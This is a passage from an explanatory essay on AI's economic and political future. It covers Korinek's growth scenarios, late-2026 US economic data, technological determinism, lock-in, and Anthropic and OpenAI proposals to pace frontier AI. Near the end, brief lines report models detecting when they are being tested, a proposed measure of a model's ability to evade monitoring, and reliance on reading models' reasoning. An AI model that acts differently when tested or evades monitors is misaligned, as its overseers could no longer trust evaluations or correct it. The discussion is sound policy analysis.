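where 0.6 is labour's share of income, *m* is the share of people's work that AI can affect, *d* is how much of that work people actually use it for, and *a* is the gain on each task, in logarithms. In the extreme scenario this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 percent, close to the 13.4 percent that the full model gives. GDP rises by more than productivity because higher returns lead investors to build more machines and data centres.

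| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of it people use AI for (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks AI does alone, out of those it is used for | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
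| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Electricians and nursing assistants do well in the extreme scenario because AI makes their work scarcer compared with everything else. A displaced accountant can't easily move into those jobs. From 2010 to 2019, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside cognitive occupations, and the model assumes that switching becomes harder when many people try it at once. Workers as a whole gain almost nothing, because they would receive 45 percent of an economy a third larger, instead of 60 percent of the smaller one.

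At 15.4 percent a year, the economy would double every four and a half years. This is still short of explosive growth, but growth could be faster than in the extreme scenario, which leaves out rapid advances in robotics. In that scenario, AI also speeds up research so little that the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been otherwise. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce the runaway research Davidson and colleagues describe. The model also leaves out politics, financial crises and catastrophes, any of which could make the outcome much worse.

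According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data, and more than one said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find work in a new occupation. Fifty-two percent expected AI to be able to run a small online business with no employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by then, while 40 percent said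 it never would.

The researchers then ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI and growth of 5.3 percent in the year to 2030. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and about 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time, even on tasks suited to it.

The public in Karger's survey, asked directly about GDP, predicted average growth of 2.4 percent a year to 2030. If GDP ended up 8.6 percent above a 2 percent path, growth over those five years would average about 3.7 percent. The two surveys asked different people, but the gap suggests that forecasts depend considerably on the question. People think of past GDP when asked about GDP, and of AI when asked about AI. The model may also overestimate growth when it converts answers about AI into GDP, because it leaves out wars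 and recessions.

### The economy in late 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to official figures reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The first estimate had been 3.4 percent. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so it grew by about 1.1 percent in those three months. The annual rate had been 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 0.2 percent at the end of 2025.

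Much of the summer's growth came from building AI. In the first estimate, investment in computers and other information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. Consumer spending also grew quickly, mostly among richer households whose shares had risen during the AI boom, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). A fall in share prices could therefore reverse some of this growth even if AI remained just as useful.

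Productivity is a better sign of whether AI is helping people work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, but only 2.1 percent over the whole year. It has grown 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle and equal to the average since 1947.

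The bureau calculated these figures before the upward revision of GDP. If all the extra output came from businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, their annual rate of output growth would rise by about 1.2 percentage points. Productivity growth over the year would then be about 2.4 percent, still within the ordinary range.

Labour's share of output in the same sector was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the past year, real hourly pay grew only half as fast as productivity. The low share is consistent with automation, but labour's share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT. The exact level is also uncertain. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' August 2026 release put the second quarter at 52.9 percent, also a record low, before new data raised the series. The figure cannot be compared with the 58 percent in the pension trustees'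 report or the 60 percent in Korinek's model, because each covers a different part of the economy or counts income differently.

The job figures are mixed, but they don't resemble mass unemployment among office workers. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, from 4.5 percent a year earlier (IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report*, 2026). Employment in finance has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*, while professional and business services, which include law and consulting firms, added a few jobs in November.

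AI may be affecting young workers first. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to others. Researchers found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger in firms that had adopted AI, so something else may be causing it.

### Why quiet figures fit both a modest and an extreme future

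All three of Korinek's scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, when AI could affect about 14 percent of people's work and people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. By the formula above, AI had by then raised productivity by a total of 0.3 to 0.4 percent. A gain that small is nearly impossible to see in GDP, since November's revision alone changed the level of GDP by about 0.2 percent.

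Reach and use then both rise along S-shaped curves, and multiplying them makes the total accelerate. The curves imply these shares of work done with AI:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Almost all the divergence in GDP comes after 2027, so ordinary growth and employment in 2026 are weak evidence of which path the economy is on. This is partly due to the model's design, which uses curves that start together. People who expect a transformation can't cite ordinary figures as support, because those figures are just as likely if little is going to change. If their forecast fits every figure for years, they need other evidence for it.

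Quiet figures do count against some forecasts, such as the 23 percent growth in 2027 that GATE's default settings implied.

### What would tell the futures apart by 2030

The unemployment rate could understate AI's effect on workers. When Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with wages that adjust immediately, unemployment stayed at 3.1 percent, but pay in cognitive jobs fell to 42 percent below what it would have been without AI. Displaced workers might also stop looking for work, and the official rate would then not count them. Karger's economists expect something like this in the rapid scenario, with unemployment of only 6 percent in 2050 despite the large fall in labor force participation.

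Several other measurements would be more informative:

- **The share of work done with AI.** This should separate first. By the middle of 2027 it would be more than twice as high on the extreme path as on the modest one, so long as surveys ask about tasks or hours and not just whether a firm uses AI at all.
- **The time saved on each task.** The modest scenario holds this constant at its 2026 level. Repeated trials with the same tasks could show whether it is growing.
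- **The gap in pay between office and manual work.** In the extreme scenario, manual workers' pay rises by about half relative to that of cognitive workers by 2030.
- **Employment and participation together.** Cognitive employment falls by 0.5 percent from its mid-2026 level in the modest scenario and by 21.5 percent in the extreme one.
- **Labour's share on one fixed definition.** It falls by less than one percentage point in the modest scenario and by almost 15 in the extreme one, far more than any likely revision.
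- **Productivity over whole years.** One strong quarter proves little, and neither does growth in output that comes from building data centres.

The model does not include robotics, so progress there needs separate attention. If factories began producing capable robots in large numbers in 2029, the economy could be close to a much larger change even if every measure above still looked modest. If AI adoption slowed and AI still did only 4 percent of the work in 2030, the extreme scenario would have been wrong about this decade, though not necessarily about the next.

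### Would GDP register a transformation?

GDP growth depends partly on how statisticians measure prices. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to third-quarter investment, mainly because of new price data. If firms spent the same amount on software but its price turns out to be lower than first estimated, statisticians infer that firms bought more of it and raise their estimate of real output, even though the software itself hasn't changed.

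AI could make this problem much larger. Suppose a family that used to pay a lawyer $3,000 gets equally good advice from an AI system for $30. If statisticians treat this as the same service at a lower price, measured real output stays the same. If they treat it as a different product, measured real output falls by $2,970, although the family has lost nothing. And if the family gets the advice through a subscription it already has, GDP may not record the advice.

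Increases in a product's output also add less to economic growth as the product takes a smaller share of spending, much as in the weak-link models. A product with 2 percent of spending adds two percentage points to growth in a year when its output doubles. If it becomes so cheap that its share falls to 0.2 percent, another doubling adds 0.2 points. An economy could therefore have nearly unlimited software, films and advice and still grow at a rate that would have been familiar in 1990.

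Some of Karger's most optimistic respondents doubted that American GDP would remain a relevant measure. They wondered whether it would include production in space and whether the United States would still exist.

One alternative is to measure welfare by how much people value their own lives. In a simple version, a lifetime's welfare is

*L* × (*v* + ln *c*),

where *L* is the length of life in years, *c* is yearly consumption compared with today's, and *v* is what a year of life is worth today in years of consumption. Suppose *v* is 5. If AI helped medicine lengthen life from 80 to 88 years, GDP per person might not change at all. Welfare would rise as much as if consumption had gone up by 65 percent, which takes about 25 years at 2 percent growth. By the same formula, consuming ten times as much would be worth about the same as living to 117 on today's income.

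The measure can also fall while GDP rises, because GDP leaves out the risk of death. Someone with 40 years left to live would value those years at about 200 times their annual consumption. If dangerous uses of AI added 0.1 percentage points to that person's annual risk of death, the loss each year would equal about a fifth of a year's consumption, enough to cancel a decade of ordinary growth.

These results depend heavily on *v*, which we can estimate only roughly from people's choices, and on the assumption that extra years are as good as earlier ones. Karger's economists were not sure that faster progress would make life better. In the rapid scenario, they expected average life satisfaction in 2050 to be 6.5 out of 10, slightly below the 6.7 that Americans reported in 2024, even though the economy would be more than twice as large.

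## Whether the transformation can be steered for the better

Growth can speed up without making life better, so people who expect a transformation also want to know how much anyone can influence it. They could try to change whether anyone builds advanced AI, how fast it improves, the order in which technologies arrive, or who benefits and who decides. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the others. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876, so the telephone would have arrived without Bell. But control of the telephone network differed by country. Britain put nearly all its telephones under the Post Office in 1912, while a private company, AT&T, ran most of the American network until 1984.

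### The case that nobody can steer

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all paid work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream following the easiest path downhill. They conclude that full automation will come whatever people prefer, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave it to others. Mechanize would profit from automation, but that doesn't make their evidence wrong.

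Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium cheaply. Once the necessary knowledge exists, many people can take the next step, so one person's restraint hardly matters. If 20 teams each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 88 percent. It is still 86 percent if one team gives up, and 65 percent if half do. With only five teams it would be 41 percent, so the argument is weaker for a technology that few companies can afford to develop.

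Societies that developed separately also ended up with similar inventions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found cities, kings, taxes, markets and irrigated fields, although the people there had been cut off from Eurasia for more than 10,000 years. This is good evidence that societies tend to discover the same broad things, but weak evidence about timing, since some of the isolated societies that Kremer compared were thousands of years behind others. The details differed too. Mexican craftsmen put wheels on small figurines but nobody built carts, and the Incas ran an empire without writing.

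### When competition decides

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe describes a mechanism he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Those that choose well win wars and markets, and the rest have to copy them or lose power. Over time, the technologies that survive are the ones that help societies compete, whether or not anybody wanted them. Dafoe thinks people who stress human choice can also be right, because the answer depends on the scale. A historian will see managers and workers making choices in a single factory, but will mostly see the effects of competition over five centuries.

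Competition should favor a technology most strongly when the technology gives a large advantage, rivals can adopt it, and those who don't are in real danger. In Japan, the shogunate restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries and let its army fall behind, which was safe as long as no stronger power threatened the country. American warships arrived in 1853, and the government that took over in 1868 soon built railways, modern factories and a conscript army. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* similarly finds, in data from many countries, that leaders who fear attack or coercion adopt policies that speed up the spread of technology.

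Advanced AI would give a very large advantage, so competition makes it hard for any one country to refuse it. But competition does much less to determine who gains. Taxes are about 25 percent of GDP in the United States and about 44 percent in France, and both countries have stayed rich and well armed for decades. Rivals can also agree on a rule that leaves none of them behind, though each must trust or check that the others are following it.

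### Who gained from industrial machinery

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity doesn't automatically raise wages. Suppose ten people in a workshop make 100 shirts a day, and a new machine lets two people make 120. Output per worker rises from 10 shirts to 60, but the owner has no reason to hire anyone else, so wages may not rise. They rise if new technology makes additional workers more useful, or if workers have enough power to demand a share of the profits.

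Acemoglu and Johnson's main example is British industrialisation. Output grew for decades before ordinary workers' real wages rose much, and many people worked longer hours in worse conditions. From about the 1840s, wages grew faster. Acemoglu and Johnson credit technologies such as railways, which created many new kinds of jobs, and later the unions and voting rights that workers fought for. Other economists give more weight to investment. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, high profits paid for the machines that eventually made workers productive enough to earn more.

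If Acemoglu and Johnson are even partly right, people influenced who gained from industrial technology but not whether it arrived. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to stop taxing work more heavily than machines and to fund AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. Barnett and his co-founders expect attempts to favour such AI to fail, because companies that can replace workers outright will outcompete the others. That objection applies less to taxes, which a government can change after the machines arrive. But the workers who won better terms in the nineteenth century could strike, which works only while employers need people.

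### Changing the order of inventions

In 2002, Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, an approach he called differential technological development. The aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive, which is compatible with his completion conjecture. Societies could eventually develop every possible technology and still develop vaccines before engineered viruses.

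Suppose a dangerous tool arrives in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent in each year between them. The total risk is about 10 percent. Bringing the defence forward by three years would cut it to 4 percent. But if AI brought the tool forward by five years, and the defence still took fifteen because clinical trials and legislation moved at their usual pace, the risk would rise to 18 percent.

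The same work can often help people both prevent harm and cause it. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them or help criminals exploit them, so the outcome may depend on who gets access to the system first. Biologists who make a flu virus more contagious to study it may improve vaccines, but they may also accidentally cause an outbreak.

### Technologies that people held back

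People have restrained some technologies, so the strongest claim of inevitability is wrong in the short run.

| Technology | What happened | What a country gained by going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No confirmed birth since Dolly the sheep in 1996 | Almost nothing |
| Nuclear power | Share of world electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% | Electricity it could also get from coal or gas |
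| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Almost completely phased out after a treaty in 1987 | Slightly cheaper refrigerators and sprays |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them | A great deal of military power |

Cloning is the least like AI. Scientists in China had cloned monkeys by 2018, so human cloning may be possible. But a cloned child would take two decades to grow up and give nobody an obvious advantage, so few people want to break the bans on human cloning and they are easy to keep.

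Nuclear power is a better comparison because it was valuable and many countries still slowed it down or gave it up. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. These decisions were only partly about caution, since high costs also contributed. Steering a technology can also make things worse. Where coal replaced reactors, its pollution probably killed more people than the reactors would have.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone, is the clearest success. Few companies made the chemicals, they could switch to substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned chemical had risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Advanced AI chips also come from very few factories, and large data centres are hard to hide.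 However, AI has no close substitute, and a country that secretly broke an AI agreement could gain far more than one that made illegal refrigerants.

Nuclear weapons, which give an enormous military advantage, may be the closest precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Treaties, inspections and security guarantees probably slowed their spread a great deal, though they did not stop the weapons from being built. Restrictions on AI might likewise affect how fast it advances and who controls it, even if they could not keep it from being built.

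### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect that if present trends continue until AI does as much research as people do, AI's research effort will grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent a year.

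They illustrate this by squeezing everything that happened from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the moon in the middle of 1929. Scientists split the atom about 200 days before the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that even a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a much riskier decision.

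If everything sped up equally, events would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people still think, learn and hold elections at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some difficult problems, but not all, can be left to future AI, which might solve them better than people can. An unsolved problem in physics can usually wait for better researchers without closing off any choices. But AI might help a terrorist design a virus before anyone has a superintelligent system they can trust to defend against it. Some solutions may also be possible only before it is clear who will lead. Countries and companies might agree to share power while none of them knows who that will be, but a clear winner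 would have little reason to sign. Slow institutions also need to start early, because a legislature that takes five years to reform itself can't do it in six months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, removing rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI, and starting work on the rights of digital beings. Most of these proposals concern who makes decisions and how well they make them. If research could not make use of so many AI workers, and the century of progress took 40 years instead of ten, these preparations would be less urgent but still mostly useful.

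### How early choices could become permanent

Lock-in is a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse once established. It can happen without AI. The United Nations Charter gave five powers permanent Security Council seats in 1945, and the same five seats still carry a veto more than 80 years later, partly because any of the five can block a change.

Most regimes end because rulers die, officials and soldiers turn against them, or foreign rivals defeat them. MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. A ruler could give AI systems fixed goals, which they could copy exactly to their successors. The systems could also enforce the ruler's laws without ever rebelling and help one country stay ahead of every other. A regime with a 2 percent chance of ending in any year has a 13 percent chance of lasting a century. If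 AI cut the annual risk to 0.01 percent, that chance would rise to 99 percent, and the regime would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

Nobody knows whether AI could make a government that stable. Copied AI systems might share a hidden flaw, and fast technological change might upset a regime. But even a modest chance that a regime could become permanent makes the decisions just before that point unusually important.

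### Why survival might not be enough

*Better Futures* also argues that humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still end up with a poor future. MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as

chance of survival × value if we survive,

where the second term is a share of the best future people could realistically achieve. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival but would then achieve only 10 percent of what it could. The expected value is 8 percent. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10 percent, while achieving the best possible future whenever we survived would raise it to 80 percent. The second improvement is 36 times as large as the first.

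The figure is as low as 10 percent, even for a future with no disease or poverty, because MacAskill thinks one moral mistake can spoil an otherwise good world. A rich society that enslaved people would fall far short of its potential, and a future society might make a similar mistake about digital minds if they turned out to have feelings. The effects of several mistakes could also multiply. If a society's total value is the product of five independent things, and it gets each half right, it achieves about 3 percent of what it could.

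The conclusion depends on that way of valuing futures. Someone who thinks a free and comfortable life for everyone is already 90 percent as good as possible would put survival first, because removing threats to survival would then add more than twice as much value as perfecting the world afterwards. Even if the gap between likely and ideal futures is large, people today may not be able to narrow it. They disagree about what a better future would contain, and a group that was sure of its answer might cause the kind of lock-in MacAskill fears.

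### Resilience and the limits of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare society for harm than plan for superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend improving resilience, which is people's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from many kinds of damage. For example, an AI model often cannot distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so they think email filters are a better place to stop fraud than the model. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and means that one leak or failure could undo the whole defence.

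Their approach works best if people survive early mistakes and have time to learn from them. A bank can recover from a fraud and change its procedures, but people could not recover from an engineered pandemic that killed everyone or from a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want better defences, so the two pairs disagree more about whether those defences would be enough than about what to do first.

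A broader objection is that nobody can predict which actions will help. The founders of OpenAI started it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control AI, and they arguably sped up the race they were worried about. This uncertainty is a strong reason to distrust detailed plans for the distant future. It counts less against measures that help people notice trouble and change course, because those don't require anyone to predict the trouble. The results of doing nothing are also no easier to predict.

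### Proposals to slow AI down

By the end of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for limits on the pace of their own work. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for a law instead of a complete pause, which he rejects as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

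The law would let regulators block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were inadequate, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It would also impose a 60-to-90-day wait to stop AI from building its own successor without people involved. Anthropic has begun a 14-day trial of such a wait and has postponed the pretraining of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

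Suppose a company takes four months to develop each model and relies on each one to build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12 percent, and a 90-day wait by 75 percent. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, made their own proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman think people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were too far beyond human understanding, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To go beyond each limit, a developer would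 have to show it had adequate safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its models do.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check that companies respected it, and what would happen if one did not. The proposal relies on an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants the law to decide. Neither proposal would stop AI development.

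### Finding something to limit

OpenAI wants to base the limits mainly on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks the abilities that come with lower scores may include some that nobody tests for today. OpenAI says that before crossing a limit, a company might have to develop, for example, a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki thinks monitoring is unlikely to improve fast enough to allow pretraining to advance at full speed.

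The proposal had problems from the start. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider scores from different labs directly comparable. Companies train on different data and test on different text, and OpenAI's published figures come from private code that outsiders cannot use.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but described three drawbacks of this one. The first is that it doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, and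 higher is better.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily cheat by changing its training so that the number looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. He also worries that limits on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's larger models have also scored better on its automated tests for misalignment, so a limit on pretraining might hold back the better-behaved models. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly detect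 when they are being tested, which makes those scores harder to interpret.

Limits on computing power would be easier to check but could miss the most capable systems. California's AI safety law of 2025 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家 reported that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, some of them far fewer. Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a better basis for limits than computing power, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

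Kaplan would combine several measures, including a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Cheating on all of them would be harder than cheating on one, but the companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

### Making a limit hold

Even with a good measure, someone has to enforce the rule on companies. In September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models to improve safety and security. According to NDTV Profit, the company says the pause set it back against its rivals and that it cannot tell whether they are being equally careful. A company in that position has reason to resume early, even if it would prefer that everyone slow down.

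Outsiders cannot easily check voluntary delays either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is finished. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and the company decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. However, in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, Anthropic told investors about a delay of more than a month. The company therefore probably did postpone something, but the disclosure does not show how much the delay slowed progress.

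Independent auditors could help if they have enough access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports audits but expects companies to find ways around rules requiring them to write risk reports. He also writes that evaluators working inside AI companies have not received all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

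Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has not shown that a pause is infeasible. The worry about authoritarian states applies to an American pause that China does not join, so he wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. A worldwide pause would need inspectors both governments trust. It would be more like nuclear arms control than the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals, but its inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can look for uranium, because a better training method can be sent in an email.

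These proposals could therefore affect how fast AI advances for months or perhaps a few years, as long as the number of leading developers stays small. There is much less reason to think that anyone could prevent advanced AI permanently. A delay would still be valuable, but mainly if people used it to improve monitoring or pass laws.

### Choices for a stalled world and a transformed one

A planner who doesn't know whether AI will stall can look for actions that would help either way. Better vaccines, more secure software and reliable employment statistics would be worth having even if AI never improved again. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates have favoured policies that keep options open, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips, and collecting data on how AI affects jobs. He considers these policies insufficient. Export controls also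 cost chipmakers sales whether or not AI stalls, so they are a less obviously safe choice than better statistics.

Governments can also write rules that take effect only if the world changes. A legislature could now pass a tax on profits that rises only when labour's share of income, on a fixed definition, falls below a certain level. If AI stalled, the higher rate would never apply. If labour's share collapsed, the tax would already be law, so its supporters would not have to win a vote after workers had lost their bargaining power. Later legislators could repeal it, but owners of capital would first have to persuade them.

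Capability limits can work in the same way. A limit set above the abilities of today's models does little harm if AI stalls below it, and it restrains companies only if progress continues. An immediate halt would give up the benefits of better AI in either case. That may be worthwhile if the danger is great enough, but it risks much more.

Some choices make sense in only one future. An animal charity that saves its money until AGI makes cultivated meat cheap will have helped few animals if AGI never comes. Borrowing heavily to build data centres is a bet on rapid progress, while relying on payroll taxes to fund pensions until 2100 is a bet against it. A student who gives up medical training because AI may replace doctors would lose a career if AI stalled. One who trains anyway might lose several years and a lot of money if AI took over the work, though most other careers would have lost their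 value too.
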